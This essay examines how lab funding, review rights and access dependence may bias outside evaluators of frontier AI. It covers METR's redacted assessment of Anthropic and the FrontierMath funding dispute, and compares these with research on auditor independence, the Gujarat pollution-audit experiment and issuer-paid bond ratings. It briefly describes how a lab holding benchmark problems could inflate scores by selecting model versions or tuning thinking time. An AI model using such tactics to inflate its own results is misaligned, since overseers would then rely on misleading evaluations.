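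Both labs disputed parts of the account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and findings and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

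Anthropic's distinction between old and new partners matters when judging paid work, because its rule for new firms seems to cover Accenture, whose AI arm Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues cite that arrangement as a case of a lab commissioning and paying for an evaluation. If the rule does cover Accenture, an evaluator paid by Anthropic has less freedom to publish than METR, which takes no money from Anthropic. Anthropic can fairly answer that a new firm is more likely to misread its systems or accidentally reveal something dangerous. But rights to correct errors and remove secrets would address those problems, so Anthropic doesn't obviously need a right to approve the whole report.

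Anthropic announced its terms for METR two days after the Reuters story. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, describes them. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two agreed on beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

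The first big test came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

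Anthropic kept its word in the sense that METR published the conclusions it wanted to, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Unconscious bias is most likely to affect judgement when evidence is this ambiguous, and readers can't check METR's judgement by weighing the redacted evidence themselves. However, information that speeds up rival developers could make the world less safe as well as cost Anthropic money, so some of the redactions may have been right on safety grounds too.

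Outsiders can see that text was redacted if the evaluator has the right to point it out, but they can't see what the evaluator never wrote in order to avoid a dispute.

### The next contract

A ban on contingent fees, which depend on the result, stops the result from affecting the current fee but not future fees, which can matter more. Suppose an evaluator makes $100,000 of profit on a test and could get six more tests from the same lab, worth another $600,000. If a harsh report would cut the chance of that future work from 90% to 70%, publishing it costs the evaluator $120,000 on average. That is more than the profit on the test itself, even though the contract contains no contingent fee.

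The calculation also depends on how many clients the evaluator has. Losing a lab that supplies 5% of the evaluator's income is a nuisance, but if the lab supplies 60%, some of the staff could lose their jobs, and everyone who works on the report knows it.

Evaluators may hope for things other than fees, such as a job or future evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes a hypothetical man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and founds an evaluation group. While he is evaluating his old company, she offers him a job there at four times his salary, and he worries that he would lose both the job and any future evaluations if his report were lukewarm. Bak-Coleman uses the example to criticize AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. He argues that its check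 on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it can't address future access.

The story contains more conflicts of interest than a real case is likely to, and its tone is mocking, but it is right about future access. A standard can ban a payment or require someone to declare a job offer, but it's hard to see how it could stop an evaluator from hoping that the lab will invite them back. The lab needn't promise anything, and the evaluator may never mention the hope to a colleague.

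A donor won't see this pressure in the evaluation itself, so they have to look at how often the lab has renewed its funding, what share of the evaluator's income the lab supplies, and whether people who worked on the report later took jobs at the lab.

### FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath involved several of these pressures, and unusually, many of its details became public. Epoch AI announced the benchmark, a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems, in November 2024. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch AI did not mention then that OpenAI had paid for the work.

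On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a new reasoning model, and said it had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. In January 2025 people noticed the acknowledgement, and some complained that mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark without knowing who was funding it.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that Epoch AI had made a mistake. Its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set that would let Epoch AI check results independently. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch AI's lead mathematician,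 Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed OpenAI's score, but Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation.

A lab that holds the benchmark problems can benefit from them without training on them. It could test ten versions of a model and present the one that scored best, or adjust how long the model thinks until the score looks good. Neither practice would break a promise not to train on the data, but either would make the score a worse measure of how the model handles unfamiliar mathematics.

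A held-out set gives only limited help with this. Suppose it contains 50 problems and a model solves 25% of the rest. If the model had no unfair advantage on the rest, it should solve 12 or 13 of the 50, but chance alone could easily move that by three in either direction. A score of 11 would not show that access had inflated the main result. Only a much lower score, perhaps five or six, would be strong evidence that it had.

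In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, well below OpenAI's figure. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a stronger internal setup or a different selection of problems, and the public model differed from the one OpenAI had shown in December. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers, the public version would probably have kept some of the advantage, so the low score is mild evidence that it didn't.

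Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money changed the problems or that Epoch AI marked OpenAI's models generously. The episode supports a more limited criticism, that Epoch AI disclosed the funding too late. For six weeks after the benchmark was announced, readers didn't know about the funding and so couldn't take it into account, and OpenAI presented its score before Epoch AI had told the public who paid. Even if the benchmark was independent, it couldn't appear so under those conditions. Epoch AI's published score for o3 embarrassed OpenAI, and publishing it did more to restore confidence than an apology could have.

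Epoch AI has since committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Disclosing data access matters because readers could not have learned from a list of payments alone that OpenAI held the answers. In March 2025, Coefficient Giving also gave $70,000 to improve the benchmark, and that December Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot of a version built on open problems.

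OpenAI also paid Epoch AI again in 2026, for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for a verifier to check answers in the open problems version. Auditing a benchmark is useful, because correct solutions are marked wrong when the answer key has errors. But OpenAI has an interest in which errors the auditors find. Suppose 20 of 300 answers are wrong, and the auditors recheck only the problems on which OpenAI's model disagreed with the key. They might correct 12 answers in the model's favour, raising its score by four percentage points, and miss the other eight, which a rival's model had solved. There is no sign that Epoch AI did this. A donor can ask how the auditors chose which problems to recheck, and whether OpenAI saw the corrected answers before other labs did.

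Those questions affect OpenAI's rivals too. In 2026 Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch AI to evaluate its AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to create.

### Pressure without payment

METR takes no money from labs, but it can't do its main work unless they give it access to models and information. This need for a lab's continued goodwill is called access dependence, and METR has described its effects more frankly than any other evaluator.

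The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, when it had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft one week before publication as a courtesy, and after they commented it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

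In return, METR let each company leave the pilot for any reason until it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not tell the public if the company left. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective call. It removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers.

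Letting companies leave silently could distort results more than the redactions. Suppose METR ran the same exercise with ten companies, and the only two with serious problems left. The public report would cover eight companies with no serious problems, and readers wouldn't know that the true rate was one in five. Four companies finished the actual pilot, and outsiders can't tell whether any others started. METR may have had little choice, because some of the four might have refused to join without a way out, and a report on four companies is much better than none.

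METR said that its need for strong working relationships had shaped the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It had set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful evaluator drops weak claims, so the question is whether METR would also have dropped a flattering claim that was equally weak. If Moore and his co-authors are right about how bias works, METR itself probably can't be sure.

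METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, described the Frontier Risk Report as more rigorous than any earlier independent study of catastrophic AI risks, but mentioned neither the silent exit nor the effect of company relationships. The update was short, and METR had already disclosed both in the Frontier Risk Report. Still, a donor checking for conflicts of interest should read an evaluator's full reports, including the footnotes, and not rely on its updates to supporters.

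METR's dependence on access hasn't stopped it from criticising labs. In the same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risks of automating AI research and wrote that the analysis did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR into its offices between the two reviews, which suggests that an evaluator can criticise Anthropic in this way without losing access. An evaluator might still lose access over criticism that threatened a launch.

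One reader commented under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That may change. Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits from 2028 by competent, financially independent auditors. METR would meet the requirement for financial independence. But a lab could still choose a different auditor, so an evaluator that wanted to be chosen would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

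## Using the evidence from audits and credit ratings

AI evaluation is too young for anyone to have measured how much lab payments bias it. But companies have hired and paid their own financial auditors for generations, and economists have compared thousands of those audits. They have also studied bond ratings from before and after the rated companies began paying for them, and run a field experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors.

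### Why a paid auditor might stay honest

Much of this research starts from an argument in *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) and a companion paper. An auditor has to learn a new client's books, so the first audit is the most expensive. To win the client, the auditor bids less than the first audit will cost and expects to make up the loss later, when it knows the books and a rival would have to start from scratch. Its future profits then depend on the client staying, and the client can use that to press for a favourable report.

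AI evaluators may be moving into the same position. An evaluator that spends months learning a lab's internal systems for a low fee or none benefits fully from that work only if the lab invites it back.

But an auditor has other clients. If it hides a problem to keep one of them and the problem comes to light, the others may leave. DeAngelo treated the profit from those other clients as a "collateral bond" that the auditor forfeits if someone catches it cheating. A simplified version of her argument says that an auditor does better by reporting a problem if:

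d × V < p × s × W

Here V is the future profit the auditor expects from the client, and d is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing that client. W is the future profit from all its other clients, p is the chance that a cover-up is discovered, and s is the share of W that the auditor would then lose.

For the evaluator hoping for six more tests from the same lab, V was $600,000 and d was 20 percentage points, so an honest report cost it $120,000 on average. Suppose also that a softened report has a 5% chance of being discovered, and that the evaluator would then lose half its other business. The table shows how the balance between these two expected losses depends on the number of clients.

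| The evaluator's clients | Average cost of reporting the problem | Average cost of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of equal size | $120,000 | $1,485,000 |
| 10 of equal size | $120,000 | $135,000 |
| 4 of equal size | $120,000 | $45,000 |
| 3 of equal size | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| 4, one of which supplies 60% of a $2.4 million total | $288,000 | $24,000 |

Honesty is clearly more profitable for a firm with 100 clients, but hiding the problem is more profitable for one with three or four, which is roughly how many labs an AI evaluator could hope to work for. For an evaluator with four equal clients, honesty would become more profitable only if the chance of exposure rose from 5% to more than 13%, and redactions lower that chance.

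Donations, like an audit firm's other clients, give an evaluator something to lose if it hides a problem. If the evaluator with four equal clients also expected $5 million in future donations, and would lose half of that after a scandal, hiding the problem would cost it another $125,000 on average. The total would be $170,000, more than the cost of reporting. So donors make a group more independent just by funding it, provided the group believes that they would notice a soft report and stop giving.

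DeAngelo's argument also depends on the other clients wanting a strict auditor. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, explains why they often do. A company buys an audit partly to convince lenders and investors, so its own clean report loses value if its auditor is found to have gone easy on another client. A lab that wants credible reports would prefer a strict evaluator for the same reason, but a lab that wants lenient ones might be drawn to an evaluator after such a scandal. Arruñada also warns against judging an audit firm's independence by its size alone, because big firms tend to have big clients, and how evenly a firm's income is spread across its clients may matter more.

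Another early critique, *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986), pointed out that nobody had shown that audits get much cheaper as the auditor learns the client's books, although the whole argument starts from that assumption. It also found the link between an audit firm's size and its chance of discovering a problem very vague.

DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both find a problem and report it. Suppose a paid evaluator with deep access to a lab has an 80% chance of finding a certain flaw and a 90% chance of reporting it if found, which gives a 72% chance of doing both. An evaluator that takes no money and sees only the public model might have a 40% chance of finding the flaw and be certain to report it. The paid evaluator is more useful as long as its chance of reporting stays above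 50%. Arruñada adds that the two steps overlap, since an auditor who would rather not report a problem may decide not to look for it.

Some evidence fits DeAngelo's prediction. *The scale and scope of the client portfolio and audit quality* reports that, among individual Chinese auditors from 2001 to 2016, those who earned more in total audit fees did better audits. But auditors whose clients were spread over many industries did worse audits, so adding clients may also stretch an auditor's expertise.

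An audit firm's overall figures can hide how much its local offices depend on particular clients. In the 1990s the largest client of each big American firm made up less than 0.2% of the sales that the firm audited. But local offices sign the contracts and write the reports, and the average client made up about 8% of the sales that its office audited. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000), a draft paper on 6,747 companies and 499 offices, tested whether offices went easier on the clients that mattered most to them. Of 2,439 companies that showed signs of financial trouble, 224 received a "going concern" report, which warns that the company may not survive another year.

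Companies that were more important to their audit office were more likely to get the warning. Larger clients also had less freedom to adjust their profits through accounting choices. Reynolds and Francis think that offices fear lawsuits and bad publicity over a big client more than losing its fees. They note that a lawsuit for a tenth of General Motors' market value would have exceeded the annual revenue of any big audit firm.

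Their method assumes that auditors are objective about small clients, so it wouldn't detect a bias towards every paying client. Francis, who held a professorship named after the audit firm KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC while it was deciding whether to stop auditors from selling consulting to their clients. He wrote that there was no evidence that depending on large clients' fees makes auditors lenient.

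### The dispute over consulting fees

Between 1993 and 1999, audit firms' income from consulting and other non-audit work grew by 26% a year, compared with 9% for audits. Critics worried that an auditor would overlook doubtful accounting to protect the more lucrative consulting contract. From February 2001, the SEC made public companies disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work, but it didn't ban consulting outright.

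Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used the first few months of disclosures from 3,074 nonfinancial companies. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, more than 95% of the companies had bought other services from their auditor, and those services made up about half of the average company's bill. The SEC had believed only about a quarter of clients did so.

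The researchers looked for signs that managers had adjusted profits to please investors. One sign was exactly meeting analysts' forecasts or beating them by a single cent per share, since a manager just short of the forecast has a strong reason to adjust profits upward. Companies that paid relatively more for consulting did this more often. A typical company was 8% more likely to meet or just beat the forecast if it ranked in the top quarter by consulting's share of the bill rather than the bottom quarter.

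Another sign was unusual accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that hasn't yet arrived as cash, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for. Companies that bought more consulting had accruals further from what a model of their industry predicted. But they were no more likely to report a slight rise in profit over the previous year. Nelson thought this was because investors at the time cared mainly about forecasts.

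Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) studied the same early disclosures and argued that the result depended on how Frankel and his co-authors had measured accruals. A fast-growing company will have many sales that customers haven't paid for yet, and it may also buy a new computer system from its auditor. Its accruals and consulting fees then rise together even if the auditor is strict. After adjusting for each company's performance, Ashbaugh and her co-authors found no systematic evidence that consulting fees compromised auditors.

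DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied a more clear-cut decision, whether an auditor issues a going concern warning. Among more than 1,000 companies in financial distress, those that paid their auditor more for consulting were no less likely to get the warning. The same was true of companies that paid higher audit fees or higher total fees.

Errors that companies later had to correct provide a different measure. *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that restated their accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that didn't. It found no significant link between restatements and the fees auditors received for designing financial information systems or for internal audit work, but some link with fees for a miscellaneous category of other services. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax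 work had fewer restatements, perhaps because the tax work taught the auditor something useful about the company. Large companies accounted for most of these patterns.

The results may conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different favours. Letting a client report one more cent of profit is a small concession on an ambiguous matter, whereas leaving out a warning that a company may go bankrupt is a large one that could get the auditor sued. Both findings could be true if fees lead auditors to make small concessions but not large ones. But Ashbaugh's reanalysis weakens even the evidence for small concessions, so the effect of fees seems to be small or hard to detect.

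Later research hasn't overturned that conclusion. DeFond and Zhang (2014) reviewed the field at length and judged that most studies find little evidence that consulting fees actually make audits worse, though investors seem to think they do. Frankel and his co-authors had already found a sign of investors' concern, as shares of companies that disclosed unexpectedly large consulting fees tended to do slightly worse than others on the day of the disclosure.

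Two later studies are closer to the worries about AI evaluators. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) found that, before the reforms of 2002, there were signs of weaker audits at companies that spent more on consulting the following year, which suggests that the hope of a sale may matter more than the current fee. Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021) found that audit offices which concentrated on consulting did worse audits even for clients who bought no consulting. This looks like distraction, which could also affect a safety nonprofit whose best staff spend their time on capability tests.

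Some of the researchers have conflicts of interest too. Zoe-Vonna Palmrose held a professorship named after the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, and she and a co-author called the way the SEC made its auditor independence rule a failure of the regulatory process. This doesn't make her results wrong, and her paper reported an association that was inconvenient for audit firms as well as several that weren't.

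A larger weakness is that every company in these studies pays its auditor for the audit. The studies compare clients who pay extra with clients who don't, so they can't detect bias that comes from the audit fee itself.

### What changed after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after using complicated deals to hide its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, together about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. By DeAngelo's reasoning, the firm therefore had a strong incentive to be strict.

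Andersen lost everything it had put at risk. Its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Many clients left, and by the end of August Andersen had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Having so much at risk hadn't deterred the people who ran the Enron account in Houston, for whom Enron was far more than 0.6% of their work. At an AI evaluator, the person who manages the relationship with a lab may likewise depend on that lab much more than the organisation does.

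Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which applies to public companies and their auditors:

- **Banned services.** An auditor can't sell an audit client services such as bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit work or the design of financial information systems. Tax advice is usually still legal if the client's audit committee approves it beforehand.
- **Partner rotation.** The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over after five years. The firm itself can stay.
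- **Audit committees.** A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, which takes that power away from the managers who prepare the accounts.
- **Job moves.** If a member of the audit team takes one of the client's top finance jobs, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year.
- **Inspection.** The Act created the PCAOB, which registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects their work and can punish them.

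Companies still pay their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt this requirement. In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

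Kinney and his co-authors found no significant link between restatements and two of the services that Congress banned, systems design and internal audit, which suggests that some of the bans were aimed at the wrong services. Falaschetti and Orlando raise a different doubt, arguing that a company's auditor is only one of several checks on its managers, and that if a rule strengthens one check, companies will partly offset it by adjusting the others. A company with a stricter auditor might, for example, see less need for tough outside directors.

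European Union rules that took effect in 2016 went further. They ban certain services, as the United States does, but also limit how much an auditor can earn from the permitted ones. An auditor's fees for other work can't exceed 70% of the average audit fee the client paid over the previous three years. If the audit cost €1 million a year, the auditor could sell that client at most €700,000 of other work. Companies must also normally change audit firms after ten years, though countries can allow extensions.

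Under another EU rule, an auditor that gets more than 15% of its total fees from one client for three years running must tell the client's audit committee and discuss the threat to independence with it. If the share stays above 15%, the committee must decide whether the auditor can continue, for two more years at most. Reynolds and Francis mention an Australian professional standard that suggested 15% as a rule of thumb for a single office.

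Hardly any AI evaluator that relied entirely on lab fees could meet the 15% limit. An evaluator with four equal clients gets 25% of its income from each, and it would need at least seven to get less than 15% from each. With four, it could comply only if their fees made up no more than 60% of its income and the rest came from donors or governments. The 70% cap is easier to apply to AI evaluators. If a lab bought $300,000 of safety tests a year, the evaluator could sell it no more than $210,000 of other work, such as capability tests.

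### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Studies of fees can't easily show what causes what, because companies choose their auditors and what to buy from them. Duflo and her co-authors avoided this problem by working with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting factories there had to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the regulator.

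The system already had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate. But factories could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so the researchers inferred that auditors often didn't take them.

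The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Half carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, about $900 per plant, when other plants reported paying about $480 on average.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
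4. In the second year, they tied the fee to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per plant and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end, the engineers also took readings at plants still under the old system, where auditors weren't expecting them. They found 56% of readings within the legal limit. The auditors had reported about 85%, so around 29% of all readings falsely showed compliance. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. A report that a plant barely passed is less likely to attract attention than one that shows very clean air.

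Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, which cut the share of false readings from about 29% to about 5%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain all of this, because several audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly over it risked much less from an accurate report.

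The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and some parts probably wouldn't work alone. Auditors could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. If plants still chose their auditors, those who got through an occasional check would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements.

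The timing gives some evidence that the accuracy bonus made auditors more careful. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling through the first year, and it jumped as soon as the bonus began. But the bonus began at all of the plants at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump. The evidence that the repeat visits helped is weaker. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if engineers had recently checked another plant they audited, presumably because they now thought any plant could be checked.

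For a donor, the plants under the old system may be the most useful part of the experiment. Their auditors were licensed, had to rotate, had limits on their workload and could be disqualified, but they still filed false reports on a large scale. Having many clients did not discipline them in the way DeAngelo described, because the clients wanted lenient reports and the regulator, which should have wanted strict ones, thought the reports so unreliable that it barely read them.

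Under the new system, auditors still reported more plants just under the limit than the engineers found there. The experiment also lasted only two years, which gave the engineers little chance to start colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, published by 3ie, which helped fund the work, partly credits the work's influence to the regulator's close involvement from the start. The design also depended on the regulator's power to make a factory accept an auditor it hadn't chosen.

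### Bond ratings when issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until the 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the bonds higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain why S&P caught up, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

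S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was stronger, either because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or because its weaker credit gave it more reason to want a better rating. Jiang and colleagues write that issuers seem to have gained bargaining power by paying. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

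That bias is small compared with the one in Gujarat, and it is an average. Agencies give ratings in whole steps, so an average rise of a fifth of a category could mean that one bond in five moved up a full category while the other four stayed where they were. If payment had an effect of the same size on an evaluator who rated a model's risk as low, moderate or high, about one report in five would put the risk a level lower and the rest would be unchanged. An outsider reading a single report could not tell whether payment had changed its rating.

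Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid, but the evidence on defaults is less reassuring. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies which had been with a rating agency for longer got better ratings than similar companies but didn't default less often. The advantage was greater for companies with more reason to mislead or pressure the agency, and investors demanded a discount on their bonds. Mählmann thinks companies learn over time how to get a good rating. A lab that has worked with the same evaluator through several releases could similarly learn what the tests measure, without anyone at the evaluator doing anything wrong.

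The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the system in which bond issuers pay for their own ratings. It points out that even in the mortgage markets behind the 2008 financial crisis, bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the bonds in roughly the right order, but not that the ratings were at the right level, since an agency could move every bond up two grades without changing the order. The level matters more for AI safety, because a lab's policy usually depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and knowing that the model is safer than last year's doesn't settle that.

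Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Regulations limit how many risky bonds some investors can hold, so a generous rating lets them buy the high-return bonds they want. An AI evaluator funded by people who are worried about AI could lean towards overstating the risks for similar reasons. Donors should consider that possibility too, including when they are the ones paying.

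### What carries over to AI evaluation

These studies suggest very different sizes of bias. Researchers struggled to detect an effect of American auditors' consulting fees, S&P's ratings rose by a fraction of a category, and Gujarat's auditors invented much of their data. Companies paid in all three cases. The clearest difference is how likely an auditor or rating agency was to be caught and punished for a false report. American auditors could face lawsuits, and bond investors can see who defaults, but hardly anyone checked Gujarat's auditors before the experiment.

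AI evaluators currently have few of the institutions that restrain American auditors. The table compares them as of late 2026.

| | Auditors of US public companies | Evaluators of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Accountants need a licence, and firms must register with the PCAOB | Anyone can call themselves an evaluator |
| Liability | Investors can sue over a negligent audit | Lawsuits by people harmed after a soft report are untested |
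| Standards | Detailed rules for both the accounts and the audit | Some rules on independence, little agreement on how to test |
| Oversight | The PCAOB inspects audits and can fine or bar firms | No body inspects evaluations |
| Clients | Hundreds or thousands for a big firm | A handful of labs |

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to adopt several of these institutions. They propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with different grades and specialities, and a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw accreditation. The government would have final approval of the nonprofit's standards. They also want rules to stop labs from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit groups.

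**Licensing.** An evaluator that loses its licence loses all its other business at once, so s in DeAngelo's inequality rises to 100%. With four equal clients and a 5% chance of exposure, hiding the problem would then cost $90,000 on average instead of $45,000. That is still less than the $120,000 cost of reporting it, so a licence alone wouldn't be enough on those numbers. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates, but the threat meant little because nobody was checking.

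**Liability.** Reynolds and Francis think the threat of lawsuits made auditors stricter with their biggest clients, and most AI evaluators face no comparable threat. But making evaluators fully liable could backfire. Arruñada argues that if the law is too harsh, auditors protect themselves by reporting only what they could prove in court, leaving out well-informed judgements that readers would find more useful. METR's November assessment of Anthropic depended on such judgements, and an evaluator that feared a lawsuit over every mistake might have published only the numbers. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith, provided they follow established good practice.

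Auditing has settled standards, so auditors can cite a rule when a client argues, and researchers can detect bias by comparing accounts with what the rules and industry averages predict. AI evaluators have much less to compare with. Nobody knows the normal rate of deception for a model of a given size, and no lab publishes a formal restatement when an evaluation turns out to be wrong. Bias could therefore be larger in AI evaluation than in auditing and still be harder to measure.

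Gujarat's repeat visits are probably the easiest part of these systems to copy. Once a lab releases a model, another team can run the same tests on it, as Epoch AI did with o3. Checking is harder when the evaluator used an unreleased version, because the second team needs the lab's permission and the same snapshot. Brundage and colleagues suggest that philanthropists, insurers and the labs pay for independent, published reviews of audit quality. A donor could copy the Gujarat design without waiting for a law by funding a second team to recheck one evaluation in five.

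Someone also has to act on the findings. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity, and the others hardly changed. In most places, a lab that receives an accurate but alarming report faces no such penalty, so it may publish the report and release the model anyway.

The rules about who may hire an auditor could carry over sooner. Under Sarbanes-Oxley the company still pays, but managers can't fire an auditor for an awkward finding. A lab could let directors with no role in product launches hire and fire its evaluators, though at OpenAI most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Agreeing to several years of work in advance would also make it harder to drop an evaluator after a bad report. That would lower d, the extra chance of losing the client. If d fell from 20 to 5 percentage points, reporting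 the problem would cost the evaluator with four equal clients $30,000 on average, while hiding it would still cost $45,000. Reporting would then be cheaper even without more clients, a licence or a regulator.

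## Checking an evaluator's safeguards

American auditors follow rules that a regulator enforces, but AI evaluators mostly write and enforce their own. METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Transluce have all published theirs. The four disagree even on whether to take the labs' money, so a donor has to read what each has promised and then look for evidence that it keeps the promise.

### Four sets of rules

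| | METR | Apollo Research | SecureBio | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from labs | Refuses them | Generally asks for fair market value | Recovers its costs on some engagements and takes nothing on others | Allows them, but had done no paid evaluations by 3 November 2026 |
| Free model use | Accepts a significant amount | Not in its published norms | Not in its published principles | Accepts it and discloses it in the research that used it |
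| Grants and gifts | Refuses gifts from frontier lab employees | Refuses grants and investments from organisations it tests or expects to test | Took a grant from the OpenAI Foundation for a separate division | Accepts them from labs and their employees, and publishes the share of its revenue |
| Payment that depends on findings | Takes no lab fees | Refuses it | Refuses it | No explicit rule, but refuses funding that gives the funder editorial control |
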